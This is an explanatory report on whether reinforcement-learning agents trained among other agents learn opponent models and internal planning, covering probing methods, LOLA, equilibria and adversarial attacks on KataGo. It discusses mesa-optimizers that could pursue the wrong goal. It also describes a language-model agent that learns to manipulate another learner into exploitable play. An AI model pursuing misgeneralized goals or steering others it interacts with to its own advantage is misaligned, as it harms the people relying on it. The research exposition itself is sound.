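# Opponent modeling in multi-agent reinforcement learning as evidence of learned internal planning

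## What opponent models and internal planning are

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment, where they may compete, cooperate or do both. An opponent model is information inside one agent about another agent's goals, beliefs, policy or next actions, even if the other agent is a teammate. Engineers have built such models into game-playing programs for decades, but it is harder to tell whether an agent has learned one on its own. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag using only screen pixels and game points. The agents learned to follow and defend in ways that looked human. This behavior suggests that they made some prediction of what others would do, but it could also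 come from many well-tuned reflexes. Telling the two apart requires looking inside the network.

### One learner, then several

In single-agent reinforcement learning, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns each state into an action or into probabilities over actions, to increase total reward over time. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which a function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a second function gives the reward. Most algorithms assume that both functions stay fixed, so an action that earned a high reward on average in some state will continue to do so.

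Add a second agent and the next state depends on what both of them do. The function becomes T(s′ | s, a, b), where b is the other agent's action. The first agent does not choose b. What it experiences is an average over the other agent's policy π:

T₁(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

The rules of the game, T, may never change. But whenever the other agent learns, its policy π changes and T₁ changes with it, so the first agent's past experience no longer matches its environment. Researchers call the environment non-stationary from that agent's point of view. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. If A always plays rock, B's best response, the policy that earns the most against A's policy, is to always play paper. Once A adapts, that is no longer the best response, although nothing B can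 see has changed.

An opponent model is one remedy. In the oldest version, fictitious play, which dates from 1951, B counts A's past moves and treats their frequencies as A's policy. If A has played rock three times and scissors once, B expects rock with probability 75% and scissors with 25%. If a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, paper earns 0.5 on average, rock 0.25 and scissors −0.75, so B plays paper. This method assumes that A's policy is fixed, which is false whenever A is learning too. Later designs train a neural network to predict the other player's moves, or keep a library of known player types and look for the closest match.

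Maisonhaute and colleagues also list the option of having no opponent model. "Independent learners" treat other agents as part of the environment, and they have performed well on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of team combat tasks. Good play among other agents is therefore weak evidence that an agent has an opponent model.

### Models that designers build in, and models that arise

Much of the literature on opponent modeling concerns components that designers add deliberately. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built a network that watches other agents move around small grids and predicts what they will do. The title refers to the human ability to represent other people's desires, beliefs and intentions, and the network learned that the agents it watched could hold false beliefs. It was trained only to predict and did not play a game itself.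 *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* describes game-playing agents whose designers also added an ability to model the opponent.

Results like these show that a network can learn to predict other agents and that the predictions can be useful. They provide little evidence about whether a network would learn to make such predictions without being explicitly trained to. Testing that requires an agent that has no component reserved for modeling other agents and no labels for their next actions, and that learns only from the reward it gets by playing. Models that arise under those conditions are emergent, and they are the relevant evidence for this report.

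A network trained on reward can fail to use a prediction of its opponent's goal even when it receives that prediction as input. This finding comes from a built-in opponent model, but it is also a warning about emergent ones. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) studied two agents racing for food on an 11-by-11 grid under fog, where each sees only its surroundings. They gave one agent a module that outputs a heatmap of where the rival is probably heading. After each episode, they labeled the module's training data with the places the rival had reached. When they trained the module and the action-choosing network together from scratch, the early heatmaps were close to noise, and the action-choosing network learned to give them almost no weight. It rarely recovered once the heatmaps became informative, so they had to train the module beforehand.

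A model-free agent is built without an explicit model of its environment or a hand-coded search procedure, but its weights may still come to encode either one during training. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports on both a standard model-free agent and one designed to use a predictive model. The second agent contains a network that its designers trained to predict the joint course of play, and it chooses actions by running simulated continuations through that network. Because prediction and lookahead are partly built into that agent, only the model-free one provides direct evidence about whether these abilities emerge through training.

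### Self-play, populations and leagues

What an agent could gain from modeling others depends on which agents it trains with. In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term this way, though some authors apply it to any agents that share a learning algorithm. In population training, many different agents train together and meet each other as partners or opponents. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents this as self-play generalized to a population of different policies.

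League training is population training in which some agents exist to find and exploit the main agent's weaknesses. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which describes a program that reached Grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II, explains the reason for using it. An agent in plain self-play can forget how to beat its earlier versions. It can then cycle through strategies, as if moving from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, always beating its latest self without improving overall. The league's "exploiter" agents try to expose flaws in the main agent rather than beat every opponent, and the main agent then has to fix those flaws.

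In self-play, the opponent always resembles the learner, so a fixed assumption about it may be good enough. Agents trained together can also adapt to one another's habits so closely that they fail with agents they haven't trained with, a problem called co-adaptation. Working out which agent it faces is more useful to a learner that meets a variety of them. When it does this from the history of the current episode, without changing its weights, researchers call it in-context inference. However, none of these training regimes requires a separate opponent model. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of league training for StarCraft II, notes in passing that once the trainer has drawn an opponent, the learner can treat it as part of the environment's dynamics and keep using ordinary single-agent algorithms.

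### What counts as planning

Nobody disputes that some game-playing programs plan. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, learns a model of its environment and then runs a hand-written tree search through it before each move. Definitions of planning in reinforcement learning grew up around programs of this sort and usually mention the explicit model, which makes them useless for asking whether a network without one has learned to plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, who studied a network that solves box-pushing puzzles alone, proposed a looser definition. A plan is a sequence of possible future actions, and an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

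- it forms plans;
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
- those plans influence what it does.

This definition of planning allows the agent to predict consequences by any method. It is similar to older definitions. Classical AI treated planning as a search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and one neuroscience definition describes it as selecting actions based on how desirable their outcomes are.

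Evaluation is the condition that excludes the most cases. Suppose an agent always opens a game with the same five moves. Its activations on the first move may well encode the other four and help produce them, but the agent may still be repeating a routine. To plan, it has to predict where the sequence leads and use that prediction in deciding whether to play it. The consequences of past actions shape any reinforcement learner's policy, so in a sense even its reflexes reflect consequences. Bush and colleagues count only planning that happens at the moment of decision. This excludes "background planning", in which an agent uses a model during training to improve a policy that it later simply executes.

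Lookahead, one component of planning, means representing future moves or states and using them to choose the present move. A network could do this along a single line of play without considering any others.

Other agents make a plan that runs several moves ahead harder to evaluate, because its consequences depend on what they do in the meantime. To judge such a plan well, an agent needs some prediction of their replies, which an opponent model can provide. Still, opponent models and planning can each exist without the other. The rock-paper-scissors tally is an opponent model, but the player who uses it only picks one move and does not plan. A robot that charts a long route while treating pedestrians as stationary obstacles is planning without an opponent model.

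### Reading a network and editing it

Researchers use two main tools to look for opponent models and planning inside a network. One is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a specified fact from the network's activations, the numbers its internal units take on as it processes an input. To build a linear probe for an opponent's next move, a researcher records the list of activations, g, at many moments of play, labels each record with the move the opponent then made, and fits a list of weights w_k for every possible move k. The probe scores each move as the product w_k · g and predicts the move with the highest score. The researcher then tests the probe on games not used to fit it. A second probe, trained on the raw observation alone, serves as a baseline. If it does as well, the first probe may be working out the answer itself, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network predicts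 the opponent's move.

A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain certain information, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this field, mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses. In games, even if an agent tracks an opponent's position and heading merely to avoid bumping into it, a probe can predict the opponent's next step from the agent's activations, because the next step can be predicted from the heading.

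Experiments have found mismatches in both directions between what a probe can decode from a network and what the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image networks that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the parts of the network that represented the objects, yet swapping in different activations there no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. For language models, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work on "amnesic probing", which removes the information a probe has found and then measures behavior. That work found that the probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the task depended on the information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*,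 describe a similar mismatch in human vision. Experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorize it.

The other tool, the intervention, directly tests whether the agent uses the information a probe finds. The researcher changes the activations and checks whether behavior changes as predicted. One method adds the probe's weights to the activations, so that g becomes g + w_k, which pushes the network toward representing answer k. If the agent uses that information, it should now act as though k were true. As a control, the researcher adds a random list of numbers of similar size, because any large enough disturbance will change behavior in some way.

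Petran and Edelkamp ran a crude version of this intervention on their foraging agent by blanking out the heatmap after training. On the map with densely packed food, the agent kept its advantage over one without the module. The module had stabilized learning, but the trained agent no longer needed it. On the sparser map, the agent did rely on the heatmap, and more so in thicker fog. An experimenter who looked only at win rates would have attributed both results to opponent modeling during play.

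Interventions can also mislead. Hu and colleagues distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does, using the zebra finch as an example. Suddenly silencing a certain song region disrupts the bird's singing at once, but the bird recovers its song after the region is permanently destroyed. The sudden silencing disrupts singing by throwing downstream circuits into disorder. Artificial networks can also compensate for a missing part, which hides a real dependence. Researchers can guard against these errors by stating beforehand what the component supposedly computes, which behavior should change, and which should stay the same.

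Few researchers have done this work on agents trained alongside other agents. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) call interpretability "anecdotal" in their field. Much of what researchers know about planning inside networks comes from agents trained alone.

### Four claims of rising strength

"The agent models its opponent" can mean several things, and people often treat evidence for a weaker version of the claim as evidence for a stronger one. Suppose that this time neither of the two foragers has a built-in heatmap.

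1. Information about the other agent can be decoded. A probe on one forager's activations recovers which food the rival will reach next, and does so better than a probe on the raw observation.
2. The information affects behavior. If a researcher edits it so that the rival appears to be heading for different food, the forager changes its own route accordingly.
3. The agent infers the information afresh for an unfamiliar agent. It meets a rival unlike any from training, receives no label saying who this is, and after some moves its internal information and its play come to fit this rival in particular.
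4. The information enters lookahead through the other agent's replies. The forager represents what the rival would do if it went left, and what would then remain to be eaten, and this bears on whether it goes left.

These are ordered by how much they demand, but a more demanding one does not always require the less demanding ones. An agent trained by self-play might look ahead using the replies it would make in its opponent's position, without ever inferring anything about the actual opponent. Another agent might identify an unfamiliar opponent's type within a few moves and then play a stored best response to that type with no lookahead, even though it would look very much like a planner to an observer.

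### Why the question matters, and where it comes from

Internal planning matters for AI safety because of the idea of a learned optimizer, a trained network that itself searches over options using some internal criterion. Evan Hubinger and colleagues called this a "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training searches over possible weights for a network that scores well. If that network also searches, its criterion need only agree with the training criterion in situations that came up during training. In other situations, the network could competently pursue the wrong goal. An agent that plans by the three conditions above nearly fits this description, since it needs some criterion for judging its plans, though that criterion need not be a bad one. Developers who want to know when to expect learned optimizers therefore have reason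 to ask whether training among other agents makes them more likely, or whether the variety of tasks is what matters.

The question has an older form in biology. In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that primate intelligence evolved mainly to handle social life, because living among companions who react to whatever one does takes more ingenuity than gathering food. Robin Dunbar later reported that primate species with larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. Katharine Milton instead emphasized foraging, especially for fruit, which ripens in scattered places at different times and so favors animals that remember and anticipate. In 2017 Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than measures of social life did. The dispute continues because brain size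 is a crude measure of flexible intelligence and species that differ in diet tend to differ in many other ways. Both hypotheses apply almost unchanged to artificial agents, and an experimenter can vary the agents' companions and their task separately, which is impossible with primate evolution. A result about networks would not settle the question for primates, however, because gradient descent is a different process from natural selection.

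## The view that learning among other agents produces models of them and lookahead

The argument for expecting planning to come from social life is older than deep learning. In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) noted that apes solve laboratory problems that require reasoning, but he knew of no case in which a wild chimpanzee had used its full reasoning powers on a practical problem. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, but they learn how by trial and error or by copying an older animal. The gorillas he watched for two months did little except eat, sleep and play. If natural selection removes abilities that animals don't need, the apes' intelligence must be for something other than getting food.

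Humphrey argued that primate intellect is for dealing with other primates. Robinson Crusoe's island tests his practical skills, but Humphrey thought Crusoe's life gets really difficult when Man Friday arrives. A social primate has to calculate what others will probably do, using evidence that keeps changing, partly because of its own actions. Humphrey compared this to chess, where any move may draw several different replies. The player needs a kind of forward planning based on a "decision tree", with the current situation at the root and a branch for each move under consideration. This account includes both an opponent model and lookahead. Humphrey also described an evolutionary "ratchet". An animal's rivals belong to its own breeding community, so once outwitting them is an advantage, each generation faces cleverer rivals than the last, until social argument takes up more time than it is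 worth.

He admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. If the thesis is right, species with more complex societies should be more intelligent, and he named wolves and orang-utans as possible exceptions. To test it, he proposed putting an animal in a situation where it could reach a goal only by adapting to conditions that kept changing, partly because of its own behavior. The animal's partner could be a computer-controlled "social robot". Multi-agent reinforcement learning comes close to that experiment, except that the subject is artificial too.

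### Autocurricula

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, make a related argument about machine learning. They imagine a solitaire game in which one player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

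An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that learners create by adapting to one another. Each time one player changes strategy, the other's best response changes too, which gives it a new problem to learn. Each player reaches new situations by pursuing reward, because the other keeps changing what earns it, so neither has to be curious or set aside time for exploring.

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues make the same point in terms of data in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024). In a small, unchanging world, a reinforcement learner ends up repeating the same actions in the same states, so it gets no new experience and stops improving. Other learners keep providing new experience at a suitable level of difficulty. A beginner training against a grandmaster would never win, so it would have no reward to learn from, but it can learn from playing other beginners.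 Competition of this kind has produced series of increasingly complex skills, most famously in the hide-and-seek agents of *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also adopt a version of Humphrey's ratchet. In theory, better social cognition helps an individual predict and control others and makes that individual harder to predict, which gives the others a reason to improve too.

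Supporters of this view acknowledge problems with it. Leibo and colleagues note that learners can fall into the cycling and forgetting that league training is meant to prevent. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues say that arms races alone eventually stop producing innovations in two-player zero-sum games, and that current multi-agent algorithms still fail to build new innovations on earlier ones. They add that when a group of organisms begins to act as a unit, its members tend to become simpler, as in social insects, whose specialized castes have reduced brains. Living with others can therefore select against individual intelligence, and a team of agents trained on a single shared reward may be more like an ant colony than like Humphrey's monkeys.

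Autocurricula also explain only why agents keep learning new behavior. Agents could meet each new challenge by learning a new reflex, so further argument is needed to show that they learn opponent models and lookahead.

### The argument in steps

Pieced together from these writers, the full argument runs as follows:

1. The best action depends on what others will do.
2. Others change, so a fixed answer goes stale.
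3. A compact predictor of others then beats a stored list of counters to them.
4. Others respond to one's own acts, so prediction must run several moves ahead.

The first step is true of most games that researchers study. It fails when one action is best whatever the others do, as in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When they play repeatedly, each player's best action again depends on how the other behaves, because each can reward or punish the other in later rounds.

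Leibo and colleagues argue for the second step at length, but the change they describe happens over the course of training. A learner can cope with that by continuing to train, replacing each fixed response with a new one. It needs more than this only if its opponents vary faster than training can update its weights, either because it meets a different opponent in each episode or because opponents change their play within an episode. Whether this step supports the view therefore depends on how the trainer picks opponents.

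Neither of the two papers on artificial agents really argues for the third step, that a predictor beats a list. The best argument for it comes from economics. *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2014) analyzes a game in which players move in turn and each sequence of moves leads to an outcome. In every round, the outcomes are drawn at random from a pool that grows over time. Naive players learn separately what to do in each game that results, while sophisticated players learn which outcomes others prefer by watching what they choose.

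A game with two players and two actions each has four possible endings. If the pool holds 20 outcomes, there are 20⁴ = 160,000 ways to assign them, and a naive first mover has to learn each one as a new game. A sophisticated first mover can instead learn the second mover's preferences, which amount to 190 comparisons between pairs of outcomes, and every choice the second mover makes reveals one of them. Robalino and Robson proved that if new outcomes arrive at an intermediate rate, a sophisticated strategy takes over the population, even when sophistication carries a small fixed disadvantage. The rate matters because naive players could eventually learn every game if new outcomes were rare enough, and nobody could learn the preferences in time if they were too common.

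Qi and Vul (2020), in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, reached a similar conclusion with simulated tournaments. Some of their agents assumed that the opponent chose at random. Others estimated from its past choices how much it cared about their payoffs, and used this to predict its next choice. A further agent played tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move. They let each strategy spread in proportion to its success, and what won depended on how much the games varied:

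| Games played | What the population became |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemmas with varying payoffs | Mostly tit-for-tat |
| Any game that treats both players alike | About 70% selfish agents without an opponent model, 30% selfish agents with one |
| Any two-player, two-action game | Mostly selfish agents with an opponent model |

The same seven strategies entered all three tournaments, so the growing advantage of an opponent model came from the variety of games. A purely social account has difficulty explaining this, because other agents have to be present to be modeled, but modeling them was worthwhile because the games varied. In both studies, the researchers also wrote the predictor themselves and let it compete. Their results show that having a predictor helps, but they don't show that a network trained on reward would learn one. Petran and Edelkamp's foraging agent learned to ignore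 predictions that its designers had supplied.

Humphrey relies on the comparison with chess for the fourth step, that prediction must run several moves ahead. Robalino and Robson's proof lends this step some support. In the proof, the strategy that takes over works backward from the last mover's preferred choice to the first mover's, and it displaces strategies that use the same information about preferences differently. But the proof is about which action a player takes, so it would hold equally for a player who had memorized the right action for every combination of preferences. Qi and Vul's successful agents predicted a single choice and looked no further than the current round. Lookahead is therefore plausible in games with many turns, but none of these arguments shows that it has to take place inside the agent.

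### Evolving networks in social dilemmas

McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, tested Humphrey's ratchet by letting the size of neural networks evolve and asking when larger ones did better. Their networks played either a repeated prisoner's dilemma or a repeated snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is the better reply to a defector.

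Each network took its own and its opponent's payoffs from the previous round as input and produced a probability of cooperating. Between input and output, it could have up to ten "cognitive" nodes, which do the computing, and up to ten "context" nodes. A context node stores the last value of one cognitive node and feeds it back in the next round, which gives the network a memory. Every network in a population of 50 played every other. Fitness was the average payoff per round minus a penalty for the number of nodes. Fitter networks had more offspring, with random mutations to their connections and size. McNally and colleagues ran ten simulations of 50,000 generations for each game. In every generation, they measured the covariance between fitness and number of nodes, which is positive when larger networks are fitter despite the penalty.

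Selection for larger networks was strongest when cooperation was rising above the level that a one-off game would produce. In the snowdrift game, it also rose with the share of networks that played something like tit-for-tat (a rank correlation of 0.20). In the prisoner's dilemma, that correlation was 0.55 when at least half of all moves were cooperative, but slightly negative when fewer were. McNally and colleagues interpret this as an arms race in which complex strategies favor further complex strategies that can outwit them. Some networks forgave one defection and retaliated after two. Others cooperated at first and then defected, and some stopped cooperating with opponents that nearly always defected, which is a crude way of telling opponents apart.

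This is good evidence that social games alone can favor larger networks despite a penalty for size, but it is much weaker evidence of planning. McNally and colleagues note that the number of nodes measures a network's potential for complex behavior, not the "wisdom" of what it does. The context nodes carry information forward from past rounds, and a network could use all twenty nodes to summarize that history and then only react to it. The experiment did not test whether any network represented an opponent's future reply. It also did not include populations evolving on a nonsocial task with changing conditions, so its results don't separate the effect of other agents from the effect of a changing environment.

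### Steering how another player learns

If the other player is learning, an agent's actions affect both that player's next move and how it plays later. Opponent shaping means acting to steer how the other player learns. It takes the idea that others respond to one's actions further than Humphrey did. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) formalized it as LOLA in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*.

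Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two players' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be the total reward each can expect. Both rewards depend on both policies. Write ∇₁ for the derivative with respect to θ₁ and ∇₂ for the derivative with respect to θ₂. An ordinary "naive" learner treats the other player as fixed and takes a step of size δ in the direction that raises its own reward:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁

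A LOLA learner assumes that player 2 is about to take a naive step of its own, with step size η:

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂

It therefore tries to increase the reward it will get after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For small steps, this is approximately V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁. Differentiating with respect to θ₁, and ignoring the way ∇₂V₁ itself depends on θ₁, gives the LOLA rule:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

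The mixed second derivative, ∇₁∇₂V₂, measures how a change in player 1's policy alters the direction in which player 2 will learn. The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much player 1 gains when player 2's policy moves, so the product favors changes to player 1's policy that lead player 2 to learn behavior that benefits player 1.

In a toy example, player 2 does player 1 a favor with probability y, and player 1 returns each favor with probability x. A favor lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3, so V₁ = (3 − x)y and V₂ = (3x − 1)y. Both probabilities start at 0.5. A naive player 1 follows only its own gradient, ∇₁V₁ = −y = −0.5, and learns to return fewer favors because each one lowers its payoff. LOLA adds the term η(∇₂V₁)(∇₁∇₂V₂). Here ∇₂V₁ = 3 − x = 2.5 and ∇₁∇₂V₂ = 3, so with η = 0.1 the term is 0.1 × 2.5 × 3 = 0.75. This brings the total gradient to +0.25, and player 1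 learns to return more favors because doing so teaches player 2 to offer them.

Foerster and colleagues tested the LOLA rule on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which steady cooperation earns each player −1 per round and steady defection −2. Over 50 training runs with exact derivatives, pairs of LOLA learners arrived at tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time and averaged −1.06, compared with 20.8% and −1.98 for pairs of naive learners. When a LOLA learner played a naive one, it outscored its opponent, −1.28 to −1.54.

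The designers wrote the lookahead in these experiments into the learning rule, not into the player that the rule produces. Each trained policy for this game consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Much as in background planning, a procedure that looks ahead produced a policy that can only react, not plan.

LOLA's opponent model is built in too. The basic version reads the other player's parameters directly. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates them from observed moves, in a game where two agents collect colored coins and taking a coin of the other's color penalizes the other agent. Agents with direct access to the parameters took coins of their own color about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for agents that estimated them. LOLA also makes an assumption about how the other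 player learns, which is false whenever that player uses LOLA too. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because they assume they can shape others without having to adapt to being shaped.

In later methods, the agent learns by trial and error to steer its opponent, without a formula for how the opponent learns. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, did this with two copies of a small language model playing repeated games. One copy updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, using its total reward across all of them, and saw a running count of past outcomes. The shaper learned to lead its opponent into exploitable play in the prisoner's dilemma.

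This comes closer to what the social view predicts, but the designers still chose a reward period that spans five of the opponent's updates, which is why steering the opponent increases the shaper's reward. We also cannot tell from higher payoffs whether the shaper represents the opponent's future learning or has merely found a pattern of moves that works. Weis and colleagues removed the separate timescales as well, and their agents came to cooperate by inferring each other's strategies during play.

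## The view that reactive rules and shared habits are enough

A skeptic can accept that other agents keep posing new problems and still doubt that anything like Humphrey's decision tree forms inside the network. Training reinforces whatever earns reward. If many reactive rules together earn enough reward, and the agent's partners have habits that suit those rules, nothing in training pushes the network to form an opponent model or a plan.

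### What an equilibrium secures

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, game theory gives an agent a good reason to ignore who its opponent is. Let u(x, y) be player 1's expected reward when player 1 uses policy x and player 2 uses policy y. Player 2 then expects −u(x, y). A pair of policies (x\*, y\*) is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing policy alone:

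u(x, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y) for every x and y

The middle term is called the value of the game. The right-hand inequality holds because player 2 cannot gain by leaving y\*, and whatever player 2 loses goes to player 1. So x\* earns at least the value against any opponent, including one with an unfamiliar style. In rock-paper-scissors, x\* means playing each move a third of the time, which breaks even on average against everyone.

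Self-play is a natural way to look for such a policy. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) notes that idealized versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. It also cites methods that approximate equilibria in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's. DeepMind's Stratego program is model-free and plays strongly without a hand-coded search.

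The argument applies more to opponent models than to planning. An agent with an equilibrium policy for chess or Go does not need information about its particular opponent, but it still has to find good moves in positions that never came up in training. One way to find them is to look ahead through the best replies of a generic strong opponent.

Even that stops being true when the opponent is weak and the agent wants to win by as much as possible. Against the player from earlier who picks rock 75% of the time and scissors 25%, the equilibrium policy earns 0 per round and always playing paper earns 0.5. Exploiting a weak opponent also earns more than equilibrium play in Kuhn poker, a betting game with three cards. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) describes the second player's viable strategies by how often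 the player bluffs with the lowest card and how often the player calls a bet with the middle one. The optimal strategy sets both frequencies to 1/3. Any other pair of frequencies has a winning counter-strategy, and the pairs fall into six regions that call for different counter-strategies. To earn more than the game's equilibrium value, the first player has to find out which region the opponent is in.

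Teams pose a different problem. Because teammates share a reward, there can be many equally good equilibria, and a player's strategy from one may not work with a teammate's strategy from another. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with a 16-round signaling game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob either guesses the number, earning 1 if right and −1 if wrong, or bails out for 0. He then learns the true number. A pair that trains together can settle on any of 4! = 24 one-to-one codes, each of which earns the full 16 points.

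If Bob meets an Alice whose code was drawn at random and keeps using his old code, he is right a quarter of the time and averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per round, which is worse than always bailing out. If he instead remembers what each signal turned out to mean and bails out on unfamiliar ones, he bails out for about three rounds, infers the fourth signal's meaning by elimination, and earns about 13 points. His memory of her code is an opponent model, but he can use it without lookahead.

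When motives are mixed, the right-hand inequality fails because player 2's loss is no longer player 1's gain. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example.

### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose a game lasts ten rounds. In each round, two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while the other player earns 0. In equilibrium, both players always defect. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so both defect then. Defecting in round nine therefore can't change what happens in round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and so on back to the first round. Always defecting guarantees at least 10 points. Now suppose the opponent is equally likely to be tit-for-tat or a player that always defects.

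| Policy | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 12 |
| Always cooperate | 10 × 3 = 30 | 10 × 0 = 0 | 15 |
| Tit-for-tat | 10 × 3 = 30 | 0 + 9 × 1 = 9 | 19.5 |
| Tit-for-tat, but defect in round ten | 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 | 0 + 9 × 1 = 9 | 20.5 |

No policy scores higher than 20.5. The opponent's first move reveals its type whatever the agent does, so the agent is uncertain only when choosing its own first move. Starting with a defection gains one point against always-defect and loses one against tit-for-tat, even if the agent cooperates in round two.

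A player who knew the opponent's type in advance but ignored the round number would cooperate with tit-for-tat and defect against the defector. This player would average 20 points, 5 more than one who always cooperates. A player using tit-for-tat gets 4.5 of those 5 extra points by remembering only the opponent's last move.

The last point comes from knowing when the game ends. An agent that looked ahead would see that tit-for-tat cannot retaliate after round ten, but an agent without lookahead could get the same point. If its input includes the round number, trial and error will teach it that defecting in round ten earns 5 where cooperating earns 3. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could announce a game of seven rounds. The planner would defect in round seven and score 23 against tit-for-tat, while the agent with the round-ten habit would cooperate to the end and score 21. (This test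 fails if the input is the number of rounds left, because then the habit carries over.)

The copied move only barely counts as an opponent model. Against these two opponents, a tit-for-tat player's record of the opponent's last move perfectly predicts the opponent's next move. A probe on the player's memory would therefore succeed, but a probe on the raw observation would do just as well.

Simple rules do well in this example because the opponent reveals its type without being tested. With a third, equally likely opponent that always cooperates, tit-for-tat averages 23, while the best possible policy averages about 29.7. That policy defects in round one as a test. If the opponent also defects in round one, it is the defector, and the agent keeps defecting. Otherwise the agent cooperates in round two. If the opponent retaliates in that round, the agent continues cooperating until the last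 round, and if not, it defects for the rest of the game. This policy needs more than one move of memory, but a stored rule with a few moves of memory can carry it out, so even deliberate testing of an opponent isn't proof of planning.

### Strange opponents and superhuman Go programs

The equilibrium argument depends on self-play getting at least close to an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, using KataGo's own network to predict its replies during the adversary's tree search. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. Training this adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The researchers then blocked this strategy with a hard-coded rule and trained again.

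The second adversary, which cost 14% of KataGo's training budget, lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. These are its results against KataGo without the hard-coded rule. A "visit" is one step in growing the search tree, and KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits:

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
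| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. An equilibrium player would win at least half its games against anyone if it played both colors equally often. KataGo won about 3% of its games against the adversary at a superhuman setting, so self-play had left it far from equilibrium.

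This undermines the equilibrium argument for why self-play agents are strong. Shared habits explain the result much better, since KataGo's skill holds up against opponents that play roughly as it does but is less reliable against others. The same fragility appears in teammates that co-adapted on a landmark task and in Capture the Flag agents that opponents learned to exploit.

KataGo is weak evidence for the view that agents don't plan, because it runs a tree search before every move and uses its own policy to predict the opponent's moves. It therefore has both lookahead and a kind of opponent model, which treats every opponent as a copy of itself. More search also made it harder to beat. KataGo's network is better evidence for reactive play, because without search it is still about as strong as a top-100 European player. That strength doesn't show whether the network looks ahead internally.

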